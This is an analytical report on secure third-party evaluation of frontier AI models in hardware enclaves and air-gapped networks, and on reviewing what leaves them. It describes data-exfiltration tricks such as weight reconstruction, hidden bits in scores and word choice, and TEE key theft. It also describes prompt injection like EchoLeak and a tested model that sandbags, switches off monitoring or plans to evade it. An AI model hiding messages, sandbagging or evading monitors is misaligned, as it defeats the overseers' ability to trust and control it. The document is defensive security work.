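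Letting the answers out was a small risk for Google, which sells access to the same model, but it would be a larger risk in an isolated environment that holds an unreleased model. The developer would be sending out encrypted text that its own staff could not read. American reviewers of hand-carried discs must treat such text as classified. An answer to a question about weapons could also be dangerous in itself. A developer that needs to rule this out has to grade the answers inside the hardware enclave and let only the scores leave.

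Trask and colleagues do not report how long the pilot took. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Their figure for the computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from NVIDIA, not from the pilot. The test used one graphics processor, but the largest models need many working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had already warned that the timing of messages between processors in such a cluster could leak information about a model.

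The pilot also fell short of its own design in ways that mostly affected AVERI. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some proprietary code that it could not inspect. Outsiders cannot exactly reproduce Google's builds of the operating system, because the builds use private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to rely on Google for part of the proof that Google could not see AVERI's prompts.

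Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Given these limitations, that claim is too strong. The pilot made it much less likely that prompts would end up in Google's training data by accident, which can happen when an evaluator sends them to an ordinary online service. It offers less protection if Google deliberately tries to read them.

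### Three kinds of evaluation

A fixed benchmark suits advance approval well because the evaluator knows all the questions and how to grade the answers before the test begins, and a table of scores is enough to report the result. The main difficulty is that if a program grades the answers inside the isolated network and makes mistakes, the evaluator may not notice, as with the search for influenza documents. Testing the grading program beforehand on answers from a public model would help.

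Approving each computation in advance is poorly suited to a search for unexpected behaviour, because each question depends on the last answer. An evaluator might notice that the model behaves oddly when a prompt mentions a deadline, then want to try different deadlines. In the 2024 rehearsal, people spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on one computation. At that rate, 50 questions would take both sides more than 22 hours.

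The developer could instead approve a chat program once and let the evaluator type any question into it. This removes the delay, but the output is free text that nobody has approved. Restricting each reply to "yes" or "no" would limit 50 replies to 50 bits, but the evaluator could learn that something odd had happened without finding out what. It seems better for the evaluator to explore freely inside the isolated environment, then write a fixed test for anything interesting and ask to release its results.

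Interpretability research examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes experiments in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, recorded activations inside hardware enclaves. On GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, the hardware protection slowed this work by about 33%, compared with 7% for ordinary use. The difference arose mostly because the recording tool makes the main processor and the graphics processors exchange many more messages, which must all be encrypted. The reported slowdown seems tolerable for research, though McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the service that Pour Demain used.

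The output is a harder problem than the speed. Bucknall and colleagues note that activations may help someone reconstruct the model. For example, suppose one part of the model multiplies a list x of 4,096 numbers by a grid of weights W to produce another list, y = Wx. If an evaluator exports x and y for 4,096 sufficiently different inputs, they can arrange the lists as the columns of two grids, X and Y, and calculate

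W = YX⁻¹.

Apart from rounding errors, this gives all 16.8 million weights in that part of the model. At two bytes per number, the exported activations take up 67 MB, much less than the evaluator's transcripts. Copying the whole model this way would require exporting roughly as much data as the weights contain, so an egress limit would still protect the whole model.

The two sides can agree to release a summary instead. The approved program might train a simple detector to recognise false answers from the activations, then report only how often the detector was right. This works if the evaluator knows what to measure. Someone who is still looking for patterns needs to see the activations, and would have to do that work inside the isolated network.

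### When approved code reveals too much

A program can do exactly what was agreed and still reveal a secret. Suppose the developer approves a program that counts how many training documents contain a phrase, and lets the evaluator choose the phrase for each run. Starting from a few words of a confidential document, a dishonest evaluator could try each possible next letter or space and keep one that gave a count above zero. Each run would release only one harmless-looking number, but the evaluator could recover a 500-character paragraph in at most 13,500 runs.

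This is the same weakness as letting an attacker choose which digits of a card number to reveal. The developer can prevent it by approving the phrases along with the program and limiting the number of runs. The developer should also compare each result with earlier ones to catch differencing.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a separate language model as a monitor and paraphraser for programs that release prose. This model could change a finding by paraphrasing it, as a typist could. It might also miss an unfamiliar trade secret, as a human reviewer might.

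### Hiding the evaluator's code

Advance approval requires the developer to read the program, which may reveal how the evaluator tests models. Bucknall and colleagues explain that evaluators might object because a developer that knows the methods can train its model to do well on the test without making the model safer.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying grids of numbers. None of the listed functions can open a network connection, so the hidden code cannot send data out by itself. The other side can read everything else, including the part that releases the result.

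This secures the routes out of the network but doesn't restrict what the result contains. A dishonest evaluator whose grading code is hidden from the developer could use only ordinary arithmetic to encode part of a secret in the last digits of a score. The developer should therefore insist on a narrower output when it cannot read all the code. For example, it could accept whole-number scores from a partly hidden program but insist on reading all the code of a program that releases text.

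### Physical attacks on the hardware

Trask and colleagues claim that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the machine's memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University contradicted this with an attack called TEE.fail. They placed inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled form, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to work out secret keys.

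Some of these were attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. A machine's owner can use such a key to sign a false report that the agreed software is running in a hardware enclave when it is running unprotected outside one. The evaluator would see a valid signature and send the prompts. The researchers also showed how to use stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors. The Google pilot relied on the same Intel and NVIDIA technologies, although there is no sign that anyone attacked it.

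Intel and AMD generally exclude this kind of physical attack from their security guarantees. Attestation helps with some other weaknesses because the report identifies software versions, so users can reject versions with known flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) gives several examples, including side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing, and memory aliasing, which makes two addresses refer to the same memory. Rejecting old versions does not help against an attack that works on fully updated machines.

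The risk from a physical attack depends on who has the machine. If the developer has it, an attack could expose the evaluator's prompts or falsify the result, but the developer already has the weights. If the evaluator has it, the weights are at risk, and few developers would accept that. The two sides could use a data centre that neither controls, with cameras and tamper-evident seals, but this would mean moving the weights out of the developer's isolated environment.

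For most benchmarks, leaving the machine with the developer seems reasonable. A developer who opened the server to steal test questions would risk a scandal for a slightly better score, and the hardware enclave still prevents accidental leaks. A government testing a model with classified questions has more to lose, and would probably want its own staff to guard the machine while the questions are on it.

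## Taking notes, code and logs out of an isolated AI environment

Advance approval works for tests that an evaluator can plan. An evaluator who also explores a model freely ends up with notes, altered code and transcripts that nobody has approved. What happens to this material depends on the kind of network and on what the evaluator wanted to find out.

### Two boundaries to cross

In the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a developer trains, studies and runs its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network. Encrypted links may join several of the developer's buildings, but the network has no outside connection. Inner networks called weight enclaves hold the models' weights, and each enclave is inside a single building.

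A finding that depends on the weights therefore has to cross two boundaries. The first is between the weight enclave and the wider SL5 network, where hardware limits how fast data can leave. The second is between the SL5 network and the outside world. No cable connects them, so someone has to carry the finding out by hand.

The rooms follow American standards for places that hold secret intelligence. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. An outside evaluator without that vetting would have a constant escort, and the developer would log everything they did. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, so the evaluator could not photograph a screen or send a message from inside.

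This network is still a goal, and the draft is meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, states on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at leading AI developers falls short of SL5.

### What evaluators need to do their work

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort evaluators' needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three access levels. The last two columns of the table apply these levels to the SL5 network. Those columns are inferred from the draft's rule that fine-tuning (further training) and interpretability research take place inside weight enclaves.

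| Access level | What the evaluator can do | Where the work would run | Records it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Ask questions and read the answers | The wider SL5 network, which passes questions to a weight enclave | Transcripts and scores |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see how likely the model thought each possible next word was, or fine-tune it on chosen examples | Partly in a weight enclave | Lists of probabilities, fine-tuning examples |
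| AL3 (white-box) | Also examine and change the model's internal activations | In a weight enclave | Activations, and code that reads them |

Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also produces records that are harder to release and slows the work. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding in weight enclaves and requires staff to test and sign all code before it runs there. An evaluator with AL3 access who fixed a bug would need the corrected code tested and signed before running it again.

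An evaluator may also have trouble bringing questions into the environment. Thiergart and colleagues require software to screen all incoming data for attacks on AI systems, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. An evaluator needs such prompts to test the model's safeguards. The software should flag them, and a staff member would then have to review them, which could reveal the test to the developer before it starts.

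Evaluators often have little time with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that OpenAI attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation like this can be conveyed in a single bit and releases no internal records, but METR had to trust that it was true.

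Evaluators who question a model over the internet receive its answers on their own computers. In Google's 2026 pilot with hardware enclaves, AVERI also took complete answers away to grade. Evaluators would lose this ability if evaluations moved into an air-gapped room, and they will want to know what they get in return.

### Gaps in the published guidance

The SL5 draft has detailed rules for imports but hardly any for reviewing exports. One of the NIST controls it adapts, AC-4(15), requires a check for "unsanctioned information" when data moves between networks. NIST includes information that is unfit for release, and lets each organisation define the term. Thiergart and colleagues define it as poisoned training data, jailbreaks and other attacks on models, so their definition would not cover a trade secret being exported. They require human review only for incoming data that the screening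 software has quarantined.

The draft is a plan for an air-gapped network, but it does not mention outside evaluators or explain how their findings would leave the network. This is a significant gap, although the draft is only a partial first version. It expects developers to add most of the controls in existing high-security standards, some of which cover exports.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, deal with outside evaluators directly. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published their report in May with support from Google, which has an interest in the terms that evaluators get. They consulted 39 experts, mostly through three workshops, and identified seven categories of risk:

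- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safety controls
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen credentials, such as passwords
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access adds to each risk. They consider access to evaluation data and results one of the least risky types overall, but give it their highest rating for accidental exposure because sensitive findings and methods could leak. They call the ratings indicative and base them largely on expert judgement.

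The report's recommended controls include "no-export environments", from which nothing leaves. The report also recommends that evaluators have policies for storing, moving and keeping transcripts, which makes sense only if transcripts leave. Both recommendations could be right for different evaluations, but the report has no procedure for deciding which findings may leave, who should review them or how long the review may take.

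*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST opened for comment on 27 July, analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their protection. A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, quotes the draft's advice to monitor models' inputs and outputs and sometimes to use an air gap. The stated purpose is to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. Monitoring a model's output could show how much text it produced for an evaluator, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular passage could leave the isolated environment.

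### Five things that must stay inside

Export desk staff need to know which secrets to look for. The table lists five kinds that could leave with an evaluator's files.

| Secret | How it could leave | Main control | What could still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hidden in a large file or copied to a disc | A cap on the total volume of exports | A small add-on to a model that the thief already has |
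| Training methods | A sentence in the notes or a number in the code | Review by someone who worked on the model | A detail that the reviewer wrongly thinks is public |
| Dangerous knowledge | The model's answers about weapons or cyberattacks | Keeping transcripts inside | A harmless-looking excerpt that supplies a missing step |
| Credentials | Passwords and access keys in code and logs | An automated search, followed by cancelling the keys | A key to a system that nobody thought to check |
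| Personal data | Details that the model repeats from its training data | Invented test cases and a search for names | A description that identifies someone without a name |

Weights are the easiest to protect at the export desk because they are so large, as long as evaluators never receive their own copy. Hurel and colleagues describe how Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to its underlying LLaMA model in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

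Training methods are much harder to protect because they can be short, and some do not look like secrets. At AL2, for example, an evaluator may want to export the scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The model calculates each list of scores, z, from a shorter internal list, h, of d numbers:

z = Wh,

where W is a grid of weights. However many lists the evaluator collects, at most d of them can be independent, meaning that nobody could produce them by scaling and adding the others. If the evaluator exports 10,000 varied lists and finds that only 8,192 are independent, d is almost certainly 8,192. This is the model's internal width, which many developers keep secret. A reviewer who looked through the file would see only numbers. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities, a closely related record, can give away such details. The desk should keep both kinds of list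 inside and release averages.

The transcripts are likely to contain dangerous knowledge because evaluators often look for it. They may use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details that are not central to the results. This works for the name of a pathogen in a report about something else, but less well if the finding is that the model can explain how to grow one, because the model's explanation is the evidence for that finding.

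A leaked credential does the least lasting harm if someone notices in time, because the developer can cancel it. Hurel and colleagues describe an attack in August 2025 in which thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data, which they searched for more passwords. The developer should therefore give the evaluator keys that expire on Friday, before the disc leaves the building.

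Personal data may appear in a model's output even if the evaluator never asks for it. Researchers have recovered parts of the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it. A search for names and telephone numbers would catch some of this data, but it would miss an unusual story from which a patient could be recognised.

### Friday's export

The following new design for the evaluator's files combines rules for hand-carried discs, output checking from health research and limits on data volume. None of the sources for those practices proposes the whole design, and nobody has tested it.

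Before the visit, both sides agree on a list of what counts as secret, such as the model's width, the contents of its training data and the design of its monitoring. A reviewer who blocks something must name the item on the list that it would reveal, and cannot block results just because they are embarrassing.

The developer also sets up a checking computer that has never been connected to any network. Files reach it on write-once discs, and everything that leaves the building passes through it. It stays in the secure area because it holds unreviewed material.

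| Item | What leaves | Approximate size | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1,000 whole numbers with fixed names | 20 KB | A filter and a second grading run |
| Notes | Six pages of plain text | 18 KB | Two independent readers |
| Test program | 40 changed lines | 2 KB | Two readers, at least one a programmer |
| Transcripts | Counts and 20 excerpts of 300 words | 36 KB | Two readers, at least one a subject specialist |

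The total is about 76 kilobytes, roughly 40,000 times smaller than the full set of files. A thief who filled the allowance with stolen weights would need about 13 million visits to take 1 TB. If reviewers read the excerpts at the same speed as the notes, each would spend about an hour and a half on both, plus some time on the code.

The grading program outputs scores as 1,000 whole numbers from 0 to 100, in an order both sides fixed in advance. On the checking computer, a simple filter rejects anything else. It then adds the test names from its own copy of the form, so a compromised grading program cannot hide anything in the names. This process does the job of a guard without a permanent connection between the networks.

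The scores could still hide 26 encryption keys of 256 bits each. Because the transcripts are still inside, staff can regrade them with a clean copy of the grading program on another machine. They release the scores only if the two runs match. This works if the program always gives the same transcript the same score, but may not work if another language model does the grading. The desk also checks the scores against earlier releases to prevent differencing.

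A model can lower its scores without touching the grading program by deliberately failing some questions. The second run would reproduce those scores exactly, so the evaluator has to detect this during the tests.

Someone retypes the six pages of notes as plain text on the checking computer. The evaluator could save an hour by writing them there to begin with. Two people then read the text without seeing each other's decisions. One helped train the model and can recognise its trade secrets, while the other works outside that team and has less reason to worry about how the results make the team look.

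Suppose the notes contain this sentence: "The model stopped reporting its errors after the second round of training on support chats." It records the finding that the model hides errors, but it also reveals part of the training process. The evaluator could instead write that the model failed to report its errors in 12 of 40 runs. This protects the training method and makes the finding more precise, but omits a possible explanation that other researchers might want to test.

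The evaluator writes the 1,200-line test program outside the isolated environment, tries it on a public model and brings it in on a write-once disc. The developer screens the disc and keeps a copy of the original program. If the evaluator changes 40 lines during the week, software on the checking computer compares the two versions and lists the changes. Reviewers then read those 40 lines instead of all 1,200, with the original beside them for context. The evaluator later makes the same changes to the copy kept outside.

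A single changed line of code can reveal a secret. If the program originally examined layers 1 to 48 of a model and the new version examines layers 1 to 61, the change reveals how many layers the developer's model has. The evaluator can avoid this by putting such numbers in a separate settings file that never leaves the isolated environment. A formatting tool can standardise the spacing, and the evaluator can delete any new comments, leaving fewer places to hide data.

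Exporting only the changes saves reviewers little work if the evaluator writes most of the program inside the isolated environment. They would still have to read nearly all of it, as with any other source code.

### Why most of the transcripts stay behind

Transcripts are harder to release than anything else the evaluator has because they are long and have no fixed format that a filter could check. The evaluator's 10,000 transcripts average about 50,000 words each, so a reviewer reading at an ordinary speed would need more than three hours for a transcript of average length.

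The third reason is that the model under test wrote most of the notes, code and logs. When a person writes notes, reviewers can ask them what a sentence means, and the developer can vet them. Neither precaution works well on a model whose honesty is in question. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as a form of insider threat, but their draft doesn't yet include defences specific to that threat.

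A model in the isolated environment could hide information in its choice of words. If it can choose between two equally natural words once in every ten words, a 300-word excerpt can carry 30 hidden bits, and 20 excerpts can carry 600, enough for two 256-bit encryption keys. Retyping the excerpts would not remove the hidden bits, because the words stay the same. The model would need access to a secret worth sending, and someone outside would need to know how to decode it, so this may be a remote danger today. It is still a reason to release few excerpts and to keep passwords out of anything the model can read.

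An excerpt can also be dangerous to software that reads it. Hurel and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant leak a user's private data. An untrustworthy model could similarly plant instructions in a transcript, which another AI system might follow if the evaluator later asks it to summarise the transcript. Evaluators should not give exported excerpts to any system that can also read private files or send messages.

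The design therefore releases mostly counts. The evaluator might report that the model tried to switch off its monitoring in 37 of 400 runs. Both sides need to agree on what qualifies as an attempt. A second person should also check a sample of the transcripts inside the isolated environment, because an automatic count can be as unreliable as EleutherAI's search for influenza documents.

A count does not show what happened, so 20 short excerpts leave the environment as well. Ten are chosen at random and ten by a rule that both sides agreed on before the tests. A subject specialist checks them for dangerous knowledge. But 300 words from a 50,000-word conversation can still mislead, so other experts may need to read the whole conversation in a supervised room on the developer's site. Charnock and colleagues say this is routine for sensitive documents in other industries.

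This is only possible if the full transcripts survive. Hurel and colleagues list data destruction among the possible terms of a contract with an evaluator. That makes sense for copies the evaluator holds, but destroying the only copy would also destroy the evidence. The developer could keep two copies in separate safes that the developer and evaluator can only open together.

The evaluator could also take away a SHA-256 digest of the whole archive to detect any later change. A digest is 256 bits long and looks like random data, so a compromised program could replace it with an encryption key. The desk should therefore release the digest only if two separately installed computers calculate the same one.

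### An urgent warning, a disputed passage and a good memory

Suppose that on Wednesday evening the model explains how to make a dangerous virus more infectious, and the evaluator believes the explanation would work. Waiting until Friday could be reckless if the developer plans to release the model on Thursday. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, but they don't suggest requiring the developer to let a warning out.

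The two sides could agree on a warning form before the visit. It might offer four levels of severity, eight categories of danger and a box to show whether the developer already knows. That allows 64 possible messages, so each form would carry six bits. The escort would have to pass the form on within an hour, without further review, to named people at the evaluator's organisation and perhaps a government institute. If only one form were allowed each day, leaking an encryption key this way would take about six weeks.

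The form has little room for hidden data, but its contents are sensitive. A thief who learned that the model could help with biological weapons would have more reason to steal it. The recipients should therefore keep the warning confidential at first. If they need details, someone with the right expertise can travel to the site and read the transcript there, so the dangerous text doesn't have to leave.

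A disputed excerpt is more difficult because the developer may have both a good and a bad reason for refusing it. For example, publishing a passage in which the model describes how it would avoid the developer's monitoring could help an attacker, but it would also embarrass the company. Under the agreed list, the reviewer can block the details of the monitoring system but not the fact that the model discussed evading it. The evaluator can offer a version without the technical details.

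If the evaluator and the developer still disagree about releasing a passage, an outside arbiter whom both accepted before the visit could read it in the secure room and decide within two working days. Until then, the evaluator should be free to report that the developer is withholding one passage, along with its length and the reason given.

Reporting what has been withheld matters because a developer's refusals to release material can distort the evidence. Suppose 6 of 20 excerpts show worrying behaviour, and the developer blocks five of those six and nothing else. Readers would see one worrying excerpt out of 15, or 7%, when the true figure was 30%. They could not detect the distortion from the published excerpts alone, but a note that five were missing would warn them.

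Export checks cannot stop evaluators from leaving with what they remember, such as the fact that a model has 61 layers. A determined person could memorise a 256-bit key by encoding it as 24 ordinary words from a list of 2,048. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies may also unintentionally pass on what they have learned.

The main protection is to show evaluators only what their tests require. Vetting and confidentiality agreements help reduce the remaining risk. Hurel and colleagues also list non-compete clauses, which seem reasonable if they stop an evaluator from building a competing model. Stopping evaluators from testing another developer's model would be a mistake, because they learn a lot by comparing developers.

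Memory also limits what a developer can suppress. Even if the desk blocked all of an evaluator's notes, the evaluator could still say that the model behaved dangerously, unless a contract forbade it. But without scores or excerpts, other people would have little reason to believe one person's recollection over a company's denial.

### What developers and evaluators stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to be strict about what leaves the network. They can correct a wrongful refusal later, but they cannot recall a training method once a competitor has it. They also remain responsible for material after it leaves, because an evaluator's office may be much less secure than an SL5 network. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor that left a folder about its work on Anthropic's models open to anyone, apparently by mistake. A developer that admits several evaluators a year depends on the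 security of all of them.

Reviewing exports also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluations can strain a developer's staff, and the best reviewers of an export are likely to be the researchers the developer can least spare. A 76-kilobyte limit keeps the review to a few hours per visit.

Evaluators have equally good reasons to worry about delay. OpenSAFELY takes up to a week to review most requests. At that pace, a review could take as long as the evaluation, and the developer might release the model before the findings arrive. The evaluator should submit material daily rather than all on Friday, and the agreement should set a deadline for each decision.

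The agreement also has to cover missed deadlines. It would be better to send any late item to the arbiter and let the evaluator announce the delay than to release or refuse the item automatically. Automatic release could let a secret out because a reviewer was busy, and automatic refusal could let the developer bury a finding by not responding.

Evaluators also fear that developers will release the reassuring results and hold back the rest. Charnock and colleagues list both misuse by attackers and reputational damage among the harms that could follow if worrying behaviour became public. A company may find it hard to separate those two concerns when its own staff decide what to release. The agreed list, the random draw and the record of refusals make selective release easier to spot, but they do not prevent it, because the developer owns the building and could end the visit.

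Like advance approval, a review of the notes and the changed code shows the developer the evaluator's methods. This is most worrying when the reviewer helped to train the model, but that person is also the most likely to recognise a secret about its training. The developer could promise to keep the reviewer off the next version until the evaluator has changed the tests, although keeping that promise would be a heavy burden.

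Keeping nearly all transcripts inside is the strictest part of the design, and it makes most sense before a model is released. Once the developer sells access to the model, any customer can produce similar conversations, so there is much less reason to withhold ordinary transcripts. Transcripts from a helpful-only version should stay inside longer, because customers can't get those answers as easily.
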